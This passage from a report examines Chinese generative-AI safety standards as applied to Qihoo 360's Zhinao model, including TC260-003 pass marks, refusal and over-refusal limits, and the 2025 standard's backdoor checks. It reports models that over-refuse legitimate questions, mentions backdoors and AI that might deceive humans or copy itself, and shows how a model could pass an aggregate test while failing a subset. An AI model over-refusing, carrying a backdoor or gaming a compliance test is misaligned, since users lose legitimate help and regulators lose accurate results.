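360's disclaimers shift risk to users by warning that some sensitive or unreasonable output may get through its filters and making users liable if they spread it. This may protect the company in a dispute with a customer, but it would be a weak defence before the CAC, because Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of the content.

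### What outsiders found

In August 2024 a girl asked a 360 children's smartwatch whether Chinese people were the smartest in the world, and her parent, in Henan province, posted the reply on social media. The reply insulted Chinese people's faces and intelligence and credited Westerners with all high-tech inventions. It also cast doubt on China's claim to have invented the compass, gunpowder, papermaking and printing, according to VOA's *Smartwatch insults Chinese as authorities struggle to tame AI* (2024).

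Zhou replied that the watch used technology from May 2022 and had taken the text from public websites, not from generative AI. He said 360 had removed the harmful material and was upgrading the watch to an AI version. China Media Project's *China's AI Hallucination Challenge* (2024) questioned this explanation because 360's online shop advertised the watch with AI voice support and the company had a history of denials about software on its children's watches. But the watch's answer began with "The following is from 360 search", which supports Zhou's account.

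If Zhou was right, the incident is not evidence about Zhinao's filters. But it exposes a weakness in using search to correct a model, because the offensive text came from search. A model that uses the same pages needs a further check on the text it retrieves.

Published tests that included Zhinao mostly measured ability. The comparison Huanqiu reported used 500 questions on basic skills, intelligence, emotional intelligence and usefulness as a work tool, and put Zhinao in the top group for basic skills. In a later test by the University of Hong Kong, a newer version, 360 Zhinao 2-o1, showed significant weaknesses in basic logic. Neither result shows how well 360 kept out prohibited content.

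On 22 December 2023, Zhinao passed an assessment of how safe, general and intelligent large models were. In Gelonghui's *360 Smart Brain 4.0 function can cover all scenarios of large model* (2024), 360 described it as China's first official test of whether large models conform to standards. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, a body under the industry ministry, ran the assessment and also passed models from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

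The Decoder's *China releases first four politically approved language models* presented the result as political clearance, but the test was separate from the CAC's procedure. Zhinao and Baidu's ERNIE Bot had already been open to the public for months. The June 2023 evaluation by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology was also outside that procedure. TechNode's *Qihoo 360's new AI product becomes first in China to pass industry* (2023) reports that the evaluation covered "basic capabilities" and that the academy's working group on large models had vice-chairs from iFlytek, Huawei and Baidu.

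### TC260-003: the requirements gain numbers

On 29 February 2024, TC260, a national standards committee on cybersecurity, published the technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). It set out how providers should assess their services and required them to submit the results when they applied for a filing. The document cannot show what officials tested Zhinao on, because it came out almost six months after Zhinao's launch and even the first draft dated from October 2023.

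It lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, obscenity and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy. The remaining two, inaccurate and unreliable content, matter mainly for services with higher safety needs, such as medical information.

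A provider first checks each source of training data. If more than 5 percent of a source's content is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider may not collect data from that source. It checks again after collection, and may not train on a source that exceeds the limit. It then tests samples of the whole training set and of the model's answers.

| Check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, inspected by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
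| Training data, inspected by software | 10% of all the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

For the software checks, the provider needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. It has to cover the 17 political and discrimination risks, with at least 200 keywords for each political risk and 100 for each type of discrimination. These minimums add up to only 2,500 keywords, so the provider chooses most of the library. The provider should also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and update it monthly.

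If a provider tests its model on 1,000 questions drawn at random from its bank, reviewers must find at least 900 of the answers free of the 31 risks for the model to pass. The provider must also test at least 1,000 questions using keywords and at least another 1,000 using a classification model, with the same 90 percent pass mark for each test.

A pass mark that allows 100 bad answers looks generous given the rules' focus on political content. One reason for it is that TC260 defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any further processing, so filters can still block some of the bad answers before users see them. 360's small model could therefore help Zhinao pass by training it, but not by filtering its answers afterwards.

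The pass mark also applies to the total, not to each risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions had the minimum of 50 for each political risk, about 200 of the 1,000 sampled questions would be political. A model could answer half of those badly and still pass if it answered everything else acceptably. The refusal test partly makes up for this, because its questions cover the same political and discrimination risks and the model must refuse at least 285 out of 300.

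A separate test limits refusals. The model may refuse no more than 15 of 300 questions on subjects that include China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a provider cannot pass by making it refuse everything sensitive. Developers find this difficult. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026), which put 2,303 questions to language models, found that some had sensitive safety mechanisms but were poor at distinguishing between questions, probably because they relied on rigid rules. An earlier benchmark, *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), also used five risk areas and 31 categories, and found considerable room for improvement in every model it tested.

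TC260's minimum sizes for the keyword library and the main question bank are recommendations, and missing them does not change the overall result. A provider that misses a binding requirement can explain an equally effective alternative or submit a plan to correct the problem. It then reports that it has "partially met" the requirements, and the CAC still has to decide whether to accept the filing. At least three responsible people must sign the report, including the company's legal representative, though one person may sign in two roles.

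### What the 2025 national standard changed

The national standard GB/T 45654—2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, incorporates most of TC260-003. Baidu, Baichuan, SenseTime and iFlytek helped draft TC260-003, but 360 did not. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists Beijing Qihoo Technology, which operates Zhinao's developer platform, among the drafters of the new standard.

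The main text kept the 90 percent pass mark for answers and the 5 percent limit on bad data from a source. The other thresholds moved to an appendix of reference methods, along with the keyword library and question banks. None of the numbers changed. The main text still requires a model to refuse clearly extreme questions and answer the rest, but the 95 and 5 percent marks for these requirements now appear only in the appendix.

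Question banks now have to cover every language a service supports and every kind of output, including images, audio and video. A multimedia model like Zhinao therefore needs considerably more testing than a set of Chinese text questions. Providers must also check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger. If a model runs on a phone or other device, the provider must install a security module there to review the model's output and keep logs.

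Other rules became looser or disappeared. TC260-003 required providers to take measures such as suspending service after a user entered prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the new standard, providers set their own limits and announce them. The main text also omits the earlier requirement to assess the chip and software supply chain, and the warning about AI that might deceive humans or copy itself. The Georgetown University researchers who published the English translation were unsure how far the authorities could enforce the stricter provisions, given the competition and how quickly Chinese companies release models.

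### Filing in 2026

A company launching a new public chatbot still needs both the algorithm filing and the service filing, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call a "dual filing" requirement in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Once the service is running, its provider must display the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on the product page. An app that needs only a registration displays a launch number instead, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

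Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label generated content under measures backed by a mandatory technical standard. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, separate rules have applied since 15 July 2026 to services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. Those rules could cover characters like the "digital humans" that 360 presented in 2023.

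The register has grown quickly. The CAC counted 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 by the end of 2025, and it reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026. Registrations of apps that use another company's model have recently grown faster than filings. They rose from 598 at the end of June 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), to 955 four months later.

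The CAC's figure for 2023 is well above the roughly 40 that TMTPost had counted by late January 2024, so the press had probably missed many filings. 360's statement about the number cleared by October 2023 is therefore more plausible than it seemed from the press counts.

Enforcement now extends well beyond new launches. According to the law firm Merits & Tree, the CAC reported in July 2026 that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products.

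The duty to name the model has become more useful as companies combine their own models with those of others. Users can no longer tell from the Zhinao brand alone whose model is answering. In April 2026, 360's online developer catalogue listed three models under the Zhinao name. 360 described one of them, "deepseek-v3-360gpt-pro", as a virtual model name for its own 360gpt-pro and for DeepSeek-V3, a model from another Chinese company.
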